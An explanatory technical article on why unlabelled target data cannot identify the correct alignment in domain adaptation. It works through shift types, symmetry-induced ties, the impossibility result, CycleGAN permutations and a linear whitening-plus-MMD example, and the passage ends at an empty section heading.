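# Why unlabelled data cannot identify the right alignment in domain adaptation, and how few labels can

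## The problem: labels in one domain, only inputs in another

Domain adaptation means adapting a classifier to data whose statistical properties differ from those of the data it learned from. A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a developer has inputs with their correct classes (labels) from one setting but only inputs from another. The usual method transforms both sets of inputs until their distributions match, expecting that the classes will then match too. But the classes can still be mismatched, and no number of unlabelled inputs would reveal this, though a few labels from the new setting may be enough.

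### A classifier that changes hospitals

Hospitals are a standard example, because scanners from different makers produce different images. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to tell from a small preview image whether a laboratory had preserved a tissue sample in formalin and paraffin or by snap-freezing. The 1,200 training slides came from the Technical University of Munich and were scanned on one model of Leica scanner. The network was right 89% of the time on other Munich slides, 81% on a public collection from a different Leica model, 56% on slides from Augsburg (a Philips scanner) and 50% on slides from Regensburg (a 3DHISTECH scanner). The Regensburg set held equal numbers of both kinds, so random guessing would also be right about 50% of the time.

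The network had not lost everything, though. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random slide of one class above a random slide of the other, was 0.72 at both hospitals, against 0.94 in Munich and 0.5 for pure guessing. So the new slides still carried usable information about the class, and part of the trouble was that the cut-off from Munich now fell in the wrong place. Domain adaptation tries to exploit this kind of situation, where the information is present and the correspondence between old and new images is missing. (The comparison can't fully separate the scanner from whatever else differs between the hospitals, but Thaeter and colleagues think colour calibration, optics and the way each machine makes its previews the likely causes.)

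Often nobody has time to label slides from the new hospital, even though that would be the obvious remedy. *Adaptive multi-stage domain unlearning for white-matter lesion segmentation*, on brain scans, describes expert annotation for a new scanner as often prohibitively slow and impractical. But unlabelled images accumulate whenever the scanner runs.

### Terms

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its class. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

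$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

$P(x)$ is the marginal distribution, which gives how often each input occurs, whatever its class. $P(y \mid x)$ is the conditional distribution of the class given the input, which we need for prediction. $P(x \mid y)$ describes what the inputs of one class look like, and $P(y)$ gives the class proportions.

The labelled training data come from a source domain with distribution $P_S$, and we want predictions on a target domain with distribution $P_T$. The target error of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it misclassifies a target example, $e_T(h) = P_T(h(x) \neq y)$. The classifier with the smallest possible target error picks, for each $x$, the class with the largest $P_T(y \mid x)$.

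In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), the developer has labelled pairs $(x,y)$ from the source domain but only inputs $x$ from the target domain. Semi-supervised domain adaptation (SSDA) adds a few labelled target examples. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes the goal of UDA as finding the target joint distribution, which reduces to finding $P_T(y \mid x)$ because the unlabelled inputs already give $P_T(x)$.

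### What changes between the domains, and what stays

Without some assumption about what the two domains share, the source labels provide no information about the target. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) notes that the domains could then differ arbitrarily, and no guarantee on accuracy is possible. The common assumptions differ in which part of the joint distribution they hold fixed.

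Covariate shift holds $P(y \mid x)$ fixed and lets $P(x)$ change. Storkey (2009), in his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives an example in which $x$ is a person's smoking habits and $y$ is lung cancer within five years. A smoking ban changes how many people have each habit, but presumably not the risk that goes with a given habit. A model that has learned $P(y \mid x)$ correctly therefore needs no change. A model too simple to learn it everywhere can still improve if the developer weights each source example by $P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, which can be estimated from inputs alone. The weighting makes the model fit best where the target inputs lie.

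Under label shift, also called prior shift, $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed and $P(y)$ changes. A disease becomes rarer, say, while the scans of sick people look as they always did. Here $P(y \mid x)$ does change, since the same ambiguous scan now more probably comes from a healthy person, yet unlabelled inputs are enough to correct for it. Suppose a dark spot appears on 80% of scans from sick patients and 30% of scans from healthy ones, and that 40% of the scans at the new hospital show it. The share of sick patients there, $\pi$, must satisfy

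$$0.8\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi) = 0.4,$$

which gives $\pi = 0.2$. Bayes' rule then turns the source's conditional probabilities into the target's.

The scanner case is different again. Suppose each image has a hidden description $z$ of the tissue, the class depends on $z$, and the scanner turns $z$ into an image $x = f_S(z)$ at the first hospital and $x = f_T(z)$ at the second. Storkey calls this domain shift and describes it as a change in the measurement system. *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations* (Vega and Greiner, 2022), the most important treatment for what follows, also gives another name from the literature, covariate observation shift. In its version, $P(z)$ and $P(y \mid z)$ are the same in both domains, so the class proportions $P(y)$ are too, but any distribution involving the observed $x$ may change.

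A one-number example shows why a classifier then breaks. Let $z$ be the true density of a tissue sample, let the sample be diseased whenever $z > 5$, and let the first scanner report $z$ itself while the second reports $z + 3$. A reading of 6 means disease at the first hospital and health at the second. The correct threshold has moved from 5 to 8, although nothing about the patients has changed. In general,

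$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid x),$$

and the factor $P(z \mid x)$ depends on how the scanner turns tissue into images. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) contains a theorem to this effect: with the hidden variable and its link to the label both fixed, a change in how the hidden variable produces $x$ removes any guarantee that $P(y \mid x)$ carries over.

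The *SCORPION* dataset (2025) is an almost literal example of the hidden-variable picture. It contains 480 regions from 48 tissue slides, each scanned by five scanners, so every region has five versions that show the same tissue with different image properties. Ordinary adaptation has no such pairs because each patient appears in only one domain, so the correspondence has to be inferred from the two distributions as wholes.

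| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, and usually $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ with it | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, and usually $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ with it | $P(x \mid y)$ |
| Domain shift (covariate observation shift) | the map from $z$ to $x$, and usually $P(x)$, $P(x \mid y)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ with it | $P(z)$ and $P(y \mid z)$, hence $P(y)$ |

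Terminology varies between papers. The thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), for instance, uses "domain shift" to mean covariate shift. In concept shift, $P(x)$ stays the same and $P(y \mid x)$ changes. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) states that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data, because estimating a conditional distribution requires simultaneous observations of both variables.

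Differences between real hospitals tend to mix these kinds of shift. *ViT-radiomics fusion for lymph node classification in ultrasound images* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that separated benign from malignant lymph nodes with 90% accuracy at its own centre but 61% at a second, where it caught only 31% of the malignant cases. The centres used different scanners. Malignant images also made up 38% of the first centre's data and 49% of the second's, and 59% of the first centre's images came from patients who had already had treatment, compared with 12% at the second. None of the three assumptions fits this combination exactly. When a small number of labelled images from the second centre were added to the training set, accuracy on the remaining images there rose to 78%.

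### Making the inputs match

If the developer knew $f_S$ and $f_T$, they could invert both to recover $z$ for every image, then train a single classifier on $z$ with the source labels. The classifier would work equally well in both domains because $P(z)$ and $P(y \mid z)$ are the same in both.

The developer doesn't know them, so marginal matching uses substitutes. The developer chooses a map $\varphi_S$ for source inputs and a map $\varphi_T$ for target inputs, both into a common space, to make the distribution of $\varphi_S(x)$ over the source as similar as possible to the distribution of $\varphi_T(x)$ over the target. Such a pair of maps is called an alignment, and the two maps may be the same. The developer then trains a classifier on the mapped, labelled source inputs and applies it to the mapped target inputs. If the two density scanners' readings average 4 at the first hospital and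 7 at the second, subtracting 3 from every reading at the second makes the distributions coincide, and the old threshold of 5 is right again.

Methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity:

- Moment matching brings summary statistics of the two sets of inputs into agreement; CORAL, which Vega and Greiner describe as matching the first two moments, is an example.
- Methods based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) look, within a chosen family of functions, for the one whose average differs most between the two sets, and pick the alignment that makes this largest difference small.
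- Adversarial training pits the map against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell source from target, and adjusts the map until the discriminator can no longer do so.

In deep networks, the map is usually most of the network. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which every layer except the last serves as the feature extractor and the last layer is the classifier. After ordinary training on the source, a modified objective brings the source and target features closer together.

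Matching the marginals alone is not enough. Kouw and Loog note that, for one MMD method, a map that sends every input to zero makes the domains identical but destroys all the information, so the method needs a constraint to rule that map out. Requiring good accuracy on the source labels also rules it out, but neither measure guarantees a correct alignment. Undoing the scanners' effects correctly makes the marginals match. Marginal matching relies on the converse, that matching marginals imply a correct alignment, which is not always true. Some alignments match the marginals but put the target examples of one class on top of the source examples of the other, which Vega and Greiner call anti-alignment.

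### What it means for data to identify an answer

This gap is a problem of identifiability. Call a pair of joint distributions $(P_S, P_T)$ admissible if it satisfies the developer's assumptions. Unlimited data in the unsupervised setting would reveal $P_S(x,y)$ and $P_T(x)$ completely, but nothing more. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all admissible pairs that share the same $P_S(x,y)$ and $P_T(x)$. Otherwise it is unidentifiable, because pairs with different values of the quantity would produce the same data.

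Without any assumptions, the source data and target inputs cannot bound the target error of a two-class classifier $h$ more tightly than between 0 and 1. The error is 0 if every target input belongs to the class that $h$ predicts and 1 if every target input belongs to the other class, and the source data and target inputs are the same in both cases.

Assumptions help by ruling out some of the possibilities that fit the data. Covariate shift sets $P_T(y \mid x)$ equal to $P_S(y \mid x)$, which identifies $P_T(y \mid x)$ wherever the source has inputs, but not elsewhere. Label shift made the dark-spot calculation possible, but that calculation would have failed if the spot had been equally common among the sick and the healthy. Under domain shift, whether the data identify the alignment depends on which maps the developer allows. If scanners can differ only by a constant offset, the two average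 readings identify the offset. With a richer family of maps, the target data may fit several alignments, and Vega and Greiner state that for arbitrary affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) the unsupervised problem is inherently unidentifiable.

The definition is all-or-nothing, which is sometimes too coarse because two possible truths can fit the data equally well even when one is far more plausible beforehand. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) study covariate shift and put a prior probability distribution over the possible truths. They measure how uncertain the target labels remain once the learner has the source and target samples. This uncertainty is a matter of degree and depends on the prior as well as the data.

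It is easy to confuse unidentifiability with having too little data. Kouw and Loog give a standard bound for the ordinary, single-domain case: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of a classifier chosen from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ exceeds its error on $n$ training examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

For 1,000 candidate classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound on sampling error falls from about 7.3 percentage points at $n = 1{,}000$ to 0.7 at $n = 100{,}000$, but more unlabelled scans do not reduce the gap between the two worlds above, where the error is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

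A poor result can also come from the optimiser, the procedure that searches for the best alignment. The MMD that Vega and Greiner minimise is not convex in the rotation they search over, so a run can stop at a local minimum, a solution better than its neighbours but worse than the best. They restart the search from several points and keep the result with the lowest MMD. This helps because a run that stopped at a local minimum usually has a clearly higher MMD than a good one, and the two can be compared without labels. When two alignments tie for the lowest MMD, more restarts will find both, but the MMD can't be used to choose between them.

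## How matching the input distributions leaves several alignments tied

Ties like this come from symmetries of the source distribution, which are transformations that move individual points but leave the distribution unchanged. For instance, reflecting a bell curve about its mean moves every point except the mean, but the curve stays the same.

To simplify the notation, we keep the source inputs fixed and look for a single map $T$ that carries target inputs onto them. If invertible maps $\varphi_S$ and $\varphi_T$ send source and target inputs into a common space, $T$ is $\varphi_T$ followed by the inverse of $\varphi_S$. $X_S$ and $X_T$ denote random source and target inputs, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as".

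1. Suppose $T$ matches the marginals, so $T(X_T) \overset{d}{=} X_S$.
2. Suppose $s$ is a symmetry of the source, so $s(X_S) \overset{d}{=} X_S$.
3. Applying $s$ to both sides of the first line gives $s(T(X_T)) \overset{d}{=} s(X_S) \overset{d}{=} X_S$.

So $T$ followed by $s$ matches exactly as well as $T$ alone. Switching from MMD to moment matching or a discriminator doesn't help, because each depends only on the distribution of the mapped inputs, which is the same for both maps.

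Conversely, if two invertible maps $T_1$ and $T_2$ both match the input distributions, they differ only by a symmetry. Let $s$ be the inverse of $T_1$ followed by $T_2$. Then $s$ takes source inputs to the target and back, leaving the source distribution unchanged, and $T_2$ is $T_1$ followed by $s$. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022), in *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, prove this for linear maps. The tied alignments therefore correspond exactly to the symmetries that the permitted maps can express.

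Whether a tie does any damage depends on what $s$ does to the classes. Let $h$ be the source classifier and $T$ the correct map. The correct alignment predicts $h(T(t))$ for a target input $t$ and the tied one predicts $h(s(T(t)))$, so they disagree on a share

$$P_S\big(h(s(x)) \neq h(x)\big)$$

of the target. If slides go into a scanner either way up equally often, a half-turn of the image is a symmetry, but a diseased sample is still diseased upside down. The share is then 0 for any classifier that ignores orientation, and the tie is harmless. If $s$ carries one class onto the other, the share is close to 1. Intermediate cases exist as well, for instance among rotations.

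*Co-regularized Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes most unsupervised methods as matching the marginals in the hope that $P(x \mid y)$ will also line up. A harmful symmetry leaves $P(x \mid y)$ misaligned even though the marginals match just as well.

### Two clusters and a reflection

This example uses the tissue scanners again, with new numbers. Half the source readings come from healthy samples and follow $N(-2,1)$, the normal distribution with mean $-2$ and variance 1. The other half come from diseased samples and follow $N(2,1)$. The best classifier calls a reading diseased when it exceeds 0. A diseased reading exceeds 0 with probability $\Phi(2) = 0.977$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and a healthy reading falls below 0 with the same probability. The classifier's accuracy on the source is therefore 97.7%.

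At the target hospital the scanner adds 10 to every reading. The developer doesn't know this and sees only two equally large clusters, centred at 8 and 12, each with variance 1.

Suppose the developer considers maps of the form $at + b$. The source readings have mean 0 and variance $1 + 2^2 = 5$, and the target readings have mean 10 and variance 5. Equal variances require $a^2 = 1$, and equal means require $b = -10a$. That leaves the shift $t - 10$ and the reflection $10 - t$. Both turn the target readings into an equal mixture of $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, which is the source distribution.

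Diseased target readings follow $N(12,1)$. The shift turns them into $N(2,1)$, so the classifier labels 97.7% of them correctly. The reflection turns them into $N(-2,1)$, so only $\Phi(-2) = 2.3\%$ of them exceed 0 and are labelled correctly. Both percentages are the same for healthy readings.

| | Shift, $t - 10$ | Reflection, $10 - t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the source distribution, by any measure | 0 | 0 |
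| Accuracy on the source | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy on the target | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The reflection is therefore an anti-alignment. The classifier is wrong 97.7% of the time, so reversing all its answers would make it 97.7% accurate. The developer lacks only one yes-or-no fact, namely which cluster is diseased.

### Two worlds with the same data

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm can find this fact in the unlabelled readings, even one that doesn't rely on marginal matching.

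Let $z$ be the reading that the source scanner would give. The target scanner gives $z + 10$ in world A and $10 - z$ in world B, much as one device may display dense tissue as bright and another as dark. Both worlds have the same source data and the same distribution of target readings, with clusters at 8 and 12, but the cluster at 12 is diseased in world A and healthy in world B. Each target reading has opposite labels in the two worlds or, where the clusters overlap, swapped label probabilities.

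Take any classifier $h$, with target errors $e_A(h)$ and $e_B(h)$. Whatever $h$ predicts for a reading of class $y$ in world A is wrong there exactly when it would be right for the opposite class, so

$$e_B(h) = P(h(t) \neq 1-y) = P(h(t) = y) = 1 - e_A(h),$$

and the two errors sum to 1. An algorithm receives a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample and returns a classifier. Since the samples have the same distribution in both worlds, the algorithm returns each classifier with the same probability in both. Its average errors therefore also sum to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

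The proof doesn't depend on the number of unlabelled scans or the power of the network, so the result holds even with a billion scans. Tossing a coin for each patient gives an error of 1/2 in both worlds, and no algorithm has a lower worst-case error.

Ben-David and colleagues state the result in terms of probability instead of averages. For any pair of samples, the returned classifier errs on at least half the target in world A or in world B. So in at least one of the worlds, the probability of an error that large is at least 1/2.

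With $K$ classes, the guarantee is even weaker. $K$ worlds can share all the data the learner sees but differ by a cyclic shift of the target labels. Each prediction is right in exactly one of these worlds, so a classifier's accuracies across them sum to 1, and in at least one world its accuracy is at most $1/K$, or 10% for ten digits.

Alignments can stay tied even under assumptions that sound quite strong, so the problem does not depend on admitting a reversed scale, which may seem odd. Ben-David and colleagues construct two worlds in which source and target points alternate along a line and every source point has label 0. The target points all have label 1 in one world and label 0 in the other, and nothing in the data shows which labels are right. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs in both domains, so no input changes its label. The marginals are also nearly indistinguishable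 to a classifier with a single threshold. Source and target points alternate within any interval, so their counts differ by at most one. With 1,000 points per domain, the shares differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The theorem concerns the worst case among the worlds the developer considers possible. A developer who knows that scanners never reverse the scale can rule out world B, which leaves the shift as the only answer.

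### The same tie in image translation

The same problem arises without a classifier when researchers train a network to translate between two kinds of image, where the goal is the map itself. *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs* (Galanti, Benaim and Wolf, 2018) uses photographs of shoes and drawings of shoe outlines as its example. The network should learn to turn each photograph into the outline of the same shoe. It trains on many photographs and many outlines, but never on a photograph paired with its own outline. Training pushes the distribution of generated outlines towards that of the real ones.

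They call this difficulty the alignment problem and introduce it with a discrete case. Let $g$ be the correct one-to-one map, and let $a$ and $a'$ be two photographs that occur equally often. Their outlines $g(a)$ and $g(a')$ then also occur equally often. The two collections provide only frequencies, so they can't reveal whether $a$ belongs with $g(a)$ or with $g(a')$. In general, $g$ followed by any rearrangement $\Pi$ of the outlines that preserves their distribution fits as well as $g$. This is the symmetry argument again, with the symmetry applied to the outlines. Galanti and colleagues likewise stress that a larger training set doesn't remove the ambiguity.

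A popular remedy is to train another network that translates back, and to require that a round trip return the original image. Galanti and colleagues show why this leaves the ambiguity in place. Suppose the forward network has learned the wrong map $h = \Pi \circ g$, which applies $g$ and then $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ is invertible, the backward network can learn $h' = g^{-1} \circ \Pi^{-1}$, and the round trip is perfect:

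$$h'(h(a)) = g^{-1}\big(\Pi^{-1}(\Pi(g(a)))\big) = a.$$

Applying the reflection in the scanner example twice also returns the original value, since $10 - (10 - t) = t$. Requiring invertibility excludes maps that merge different inputs, such as the map that sends everything to zero, but it doesn't exclude swapping the classes, because the swap can be undone exactly. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the round-trip requirement improves results in practice, but they attribute the success of these methods mostly to the simplicity of the maps that networks learn. This explanation requires the extra assumption that the correct map is simple.

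CycleGAN, the best-known method with a round-trip requirement, trains a network $G$ from domain $X$ to domain $Y$ and a network $F$ from $Y$ to $X$. Its loss combines the mismatch between $G(x)$ and the real $Y$ images, the mismatch between $F(y)$ and the real $X$ images, and the average round-trip error in both directions. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, find all pairs $(G,F)$ with zero loss. If $(G,F)$ is one such pair and $\varphi$ is a symmetry of $X$, then $(G \circ \varphi,\ \varphi^{-1} \circ F)$ is another. Conversely, any two zero-loss pairs differ by exactly one symmetry. So if a zero-loss pair exists, there are as many as $X$ has symmetries, and the loss cannot distinguish them.

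Moriakov and colleagues also tested whether a network would learn a wrong solution. They trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into itself, so the natural solution was to leave every image unchanged. A separate classifier identified the digits before and after translation. The network tended to permute the digits, for example swapping 2s and 6s. Moriakov and colleagues suggest that the network separates which digit an image shows from the style of the handwriting, in which case any permutation of the ten digits is a symmetry. Strictly, this requires the permuted digits to be equally common. Only one of the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ permutations is right.

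CycleGAN can also be trained with an identity loss, which penalizes the networks for changing an image and can break ties when the two domains look alike. Moriakov and colleagues show that composing a solution with $\varphi$ increases the total loss through this penalty by at most $2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\varphi(x) - x\rVert$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight, up to a factor that depends on how much $\varphi^{-1}$ can stretch distances. When the domains are very different, such as two types of medical scan, the correct translation has to change the image a lot, so the developer must keep $\alpha$ small, which makes the penalty much less effective at breaking ties.

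In the scanner example, the penalty barely helps at any weight. The shift moves every target reading by 10. The reflection moves a reading of 8 by 6 and a reading of 12 by 14, with an average of 10.001 over the whole target distribution. Using squared distances would favour the shift, whose average would be 100 against 120 for the reflection, but it would also favour the shift in world B, where the shift is wrong.

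Moriakov and colleagues also tested networks that translate brain scans between two types of MRI image (T1 and FLAIR). They supposed that flipping a brain from left to right is nearly a symmetry, and they compared each network's output with a flipped copy. Without the identity loss, flipping raised the CycleGAN loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although in translation from T1 to FLAIR it lowered agreement with the true scan, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels. With an identity weight of 10, flipping raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31, which removed the near-tie, but the unflipped output was hardly more accurate, at 24.6 decibels. They trained one model per weight, so small differences between models don't mean much. A flip like this would be harmful if the scan were used to tell which side a tumour is on, but not if it were used only to tell whether the patient has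 one.

### Is exact symmetry too rare to matter?

Few real distributions are perfect mirror images of themselves. Gulrajani and Hashimoto expect that complex real-world data without simple symmetries will have identifiable maps, and they have good evidence for linear maps on MNIST. They compressed each image to 32 numbers and enlarged the set to a million images with artificial variations. At 95% confidence, any two matching linear maps send the same image, scaled to length 1, to points at most 0.16 apart. The median distance from an image to the nearest one showing a different digit was 0.51, so the matching linear maps are all practically the same.

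A near-symmetry can still lead a developer to the wrong map when data are limited. Suppose 52% of patients at both hospitals are diseased, and the developer knows the two shares are equal. The reflection puts 48% of the readings in the cluster at 2, where the source has 52%, so it no longer matches exactly. If the developer has 300 readings from each hospital and picks the map that better reproduces the source's share of readings above 0, they will choose the reflection about 38% of the time. With 10,000 readings from each, they will choose it less than once in 5,000 attempts. More unlabelled data therefore help here, unlike in the two-worlds case.

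But this depends on knowing that the class proportions are equal, and often they aren't, as in the lymph-node study described earlier. Suppose 30% of the source patients are diseased and 70% of the target readings lie in the cluster at 12. Perhaps the scanner adds 10 and the disease has become more common, or perhaps it reverses the scale and the disease is as common as before. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so the two alignments are exactly tied again, even though neither distribution is symmetric. A developer who assumes equal proportions will find that only the reflection matches, and will choose the wrong alignment if the disease has become more common.

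Allowing more flexible maps creates ties again, even when the class proportions are equal and known. Suppose 30% of patients are diseased at both hospitals. Among maps of the form $at + b$, only the shift now matches the distributions. But a map that reverses the ranks also matches them exactly, and it is continuous and invertible. It sends the target reading at the 10th percentile to the source reading at the 90th, and does the same for every other percentile. The diseased 30% of target patients are therefore mapped to the lowest source readings, which belong to healthy patients. The 30% of target patients with the lowest readings, who are healthy, are mapped to the source readings of diseased patients. Only the middle 40% keep their class, so accuracy is about 40%.

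The same trick works on nearly any continuous distribution if we first transform it into a symmetric one, then apply the symmetry and transform back. Moriakov and colleagues use it to show that if a smooth, invertible network can generate a set of images from Gaussian noise, every rotation of the noise produces a smooth symmetry of the images. They think this condition is realistic because generative networks of roughly this kind produce convincing photographs. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) cites results that such symmetries exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. It also shows existing methods that rely on matching alone turning a handwritten 7 into a different, rotated digit. Recent remedies add information. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) matches several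 conditional distributions together, while the method of Shrestha and colleagues needs one correctly paired example and a sparsity assumption.

A network won't necessarily learn a symmetry just because it exists. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the architecture is a large part of why CycleGAN doesn't permute classes more often, and Gulrajani and Hashimoto have some evidence for this from domain adaptation. They adapted from MNIST to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, using an adversarial method that trains separate source and target encoders. They trained each type of encoder from sixteen random seeds and kept the eight models with the best matching objective. Small fully connected networks had many ties and linear maps had fewer, while small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, had essentially none. These encoders didn't have to be invertible, which allows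 additional ties. In earlier experiments with invertible maps, Gulrajani and Hashimoto had found the correct digits quite reliably. Across the three types of encoder, the matching objective on held-out data showed no correlation with target accuracy, so a developer couldn't have used it to tell which type to trust.

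## The linear case: whitening, an unknown rotation and a search by MMD

Flexible maps can create ties on nearly any distribution, usually far too many to list, but affine maps are simple enough that we can work out all their ties. Vega and Greiner study the affine case. Their method is much smaller than today's deep networks, but a reader can check every step on paper.

### What the mean and covariance settle

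In their model, a sample has a hidden description $z$ made up of $p$ numbers, and each domain turns it into measurements with its own affine map:

$$x_S = \theta_S z + \mu_S, \qquad x_T = \theta_T z + \mu_T.$$

As in the scanner case, $z$ has the same distribution and the same relation to the class in both domains. The domains can have different numbers of measurements. For example, MNIST images have 784 pixels and USPS images have 256, but the model allows both to come from the same five hidden numbers.

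The units of $z$ are arbitrary. *Machine learning for medical applications with limited data* (Vega Romero, 2022), a doctoral thesis that also contains this method, gives the example of two weighing scales, one in kilograms and one in pounds. The hidden weight could be in kilograms, pounds or standard deviations from the mean, and each choice describes the readings equally well. We can therefore pick units in which $z$ has mean 0 and covariance matrix $I$, the identity. Each hidden number then has variance 1, and no two are correlated.

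Take one domain and drop its subscript. The mean of $x$ is $\mu$, which unlabelled inputs reveal. Its covariance matrix is $\Sigma = \theta\theta^\top$, which they also reveal, and the question is how much this tells us about $\theta$. Write

$$\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top,$$

where the $p$ columns of $U$ are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. One solution is $\theta = U\Lambda^{1/2}$. But we can insert any orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which $QQ^\top = I$:

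$$\theta = U\Lambda^{1/2}Q \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta\theta^\top = U\Lambda^{1/2}QQ^\top\Lambda^{1/2}U^\top = \Sigma.$$

There are no other solutions. For any $\theta$ with $\theta\theta^\top = \Sigma$, let $Q = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top\theta$. Then $QQ^\top = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top\Sigma U\Lambda^{-1/2} = I$, so $Q$ is orthogonal, and $\theta = U\Lambda^{1/2}Q$. The mean and covariance therefore determine $\theta$ only up to an orthogonal matrix.

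To recover $z$ from $x$, Vega and Greiner use the least-squares inverse $z = (\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top(x-\mu)$. Here $\theta^\top\theta = Q^\top\Lambda Q$, and substituting gives

$$z = Q^\top \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - \mu).$$

From right to left, this formula subtracts the mean, measures the result along each principal component, divides by the standard deviation along that component, and then rotates or reflects. The first three steps are whitening, and they require only unlabelled inputs. The last step requires $Q$, which has $p(p-1)/2$ free parameters: 1 when $p = 2$, 10 when $p = 5$ and 78 when $p = 13$. When $p = 1$, $Q$ can only be $1$ or $-1$, which give the shift and the reflection, respectively, in the earlier scanner example.

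Each domain has its own $Q$, but only the target's matters. The axes of $z$ are as arbitrary as its units, so we can let $z$ be the whitened source input, which I'll call $u$.

Let $v$ be the whitened target input. The task is then to find a single orthogonal matrix $Q$ for which $Q^\top v$ has the same distribution as $u$.

Methods that match only the first two moments, such as CORAL, can't find the rotation $Q$, because $Q^\top v$ has mean 0 and covariance $I$ whatever $Q$ is. Whitening both domains and stopping there amounts to guessing that $Q = I$. Suppose stain depth varies more than tissue texture on one scanner and less on another. The first principal component is then stain in one domain and texture in the other, so whitening aligns the stain of one with the texture of the other.

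Vega Romero tried whitening on brain scans from four sites, each with 21 to 23 participants, about half of whom had schizophrenia, and tested whether adding a second site's labelled scans to the training set helped a classifier at the first. When each site was whitened separately, the added scans lowered accuracy in all 12 pairings. At site 4, for example, accuracy was 71.4% with the site's own data alone and between 47.3% and 52.6% with another site's added. Misaligned components could explain this, but so could the small samples. Each participant had 300 features. When features outnumber participants, whitening along every available component makes all the training participants equally distant from one another, which destroys the class information.

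Because these sites had labels, Vega Romero could also fit an affine map that matched the mean and covariance of each class separately. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.6 points in 9 of the 12 pairings, but lowered it by 7 to 9 points in the other three, which all had site 3 as the target. Without target labels, the class means and covariances aren't available, so the search for $Q$ has to use the shape of the whole distribution.

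### Measuring the mismatch

The MMD is the largest difference in averages over a chosen family of functions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, build this family from a kernel $k(a,b)$, which scores how similar two points are. The functions are, roughly, weighted sums of kernel bumps, with a limit on their overall size. A common kernel is the Gaussian,

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

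which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$.

Nobody has to search through the functions one by one, because the maximum has a closed form. Write $w = Q^\top v$ for a rotated target point, and let $u'$ and $w'$ be independent second draws. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(w,w') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,w).$$

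With samples, we estimate the expectations by averaging over pairs of points. The first two terms measure how tightly each domain clusters, and the third measures how close the domains are to each other. Rotating all the target points together leaves the distances among them unchanged, so with a Gaussian kernel the first two terms don't depend on $Q$. Minimising the MMD over $Q$ therefore means maximising the average similarity between source and target points.

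The kernel must detect differences beyond means and covariances. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists the Gaussian kernel as characteristic, which means the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the linear kernel, $k(a,b) = a^\top b$, as not characteristic. With the linear kernel, the MMD is the distance between the two means. Both means are 0 after whitening, so the MMD would be 0 for every $Q$.

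A two-dimensional example shows what the search sees. Let the first hidden number be $+1$ for a diseased sample and $-1$ for a healthy one, with both equally common. Let the second be a standard normal variable unrelated to disease. The source classifier uses the sign of the first number. Now turn the target by some angle away from its correct position, and compute the MMD for a Gaussian kernel of width 1:

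| Error in the rotation | Squared MMD | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 100% |
| 45° | 0.033 | 84% |
| 90° | 0.049 | 50% |
| 135° | 0.033 | 16% |
| 180° | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy falls steadily while the MMD rises and comes back down. A search that starts less than 90° from the correct alignment converges to it, while one that starts further away converges to the anti-alignment, where the MMD is the same.

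### Which alignments tie

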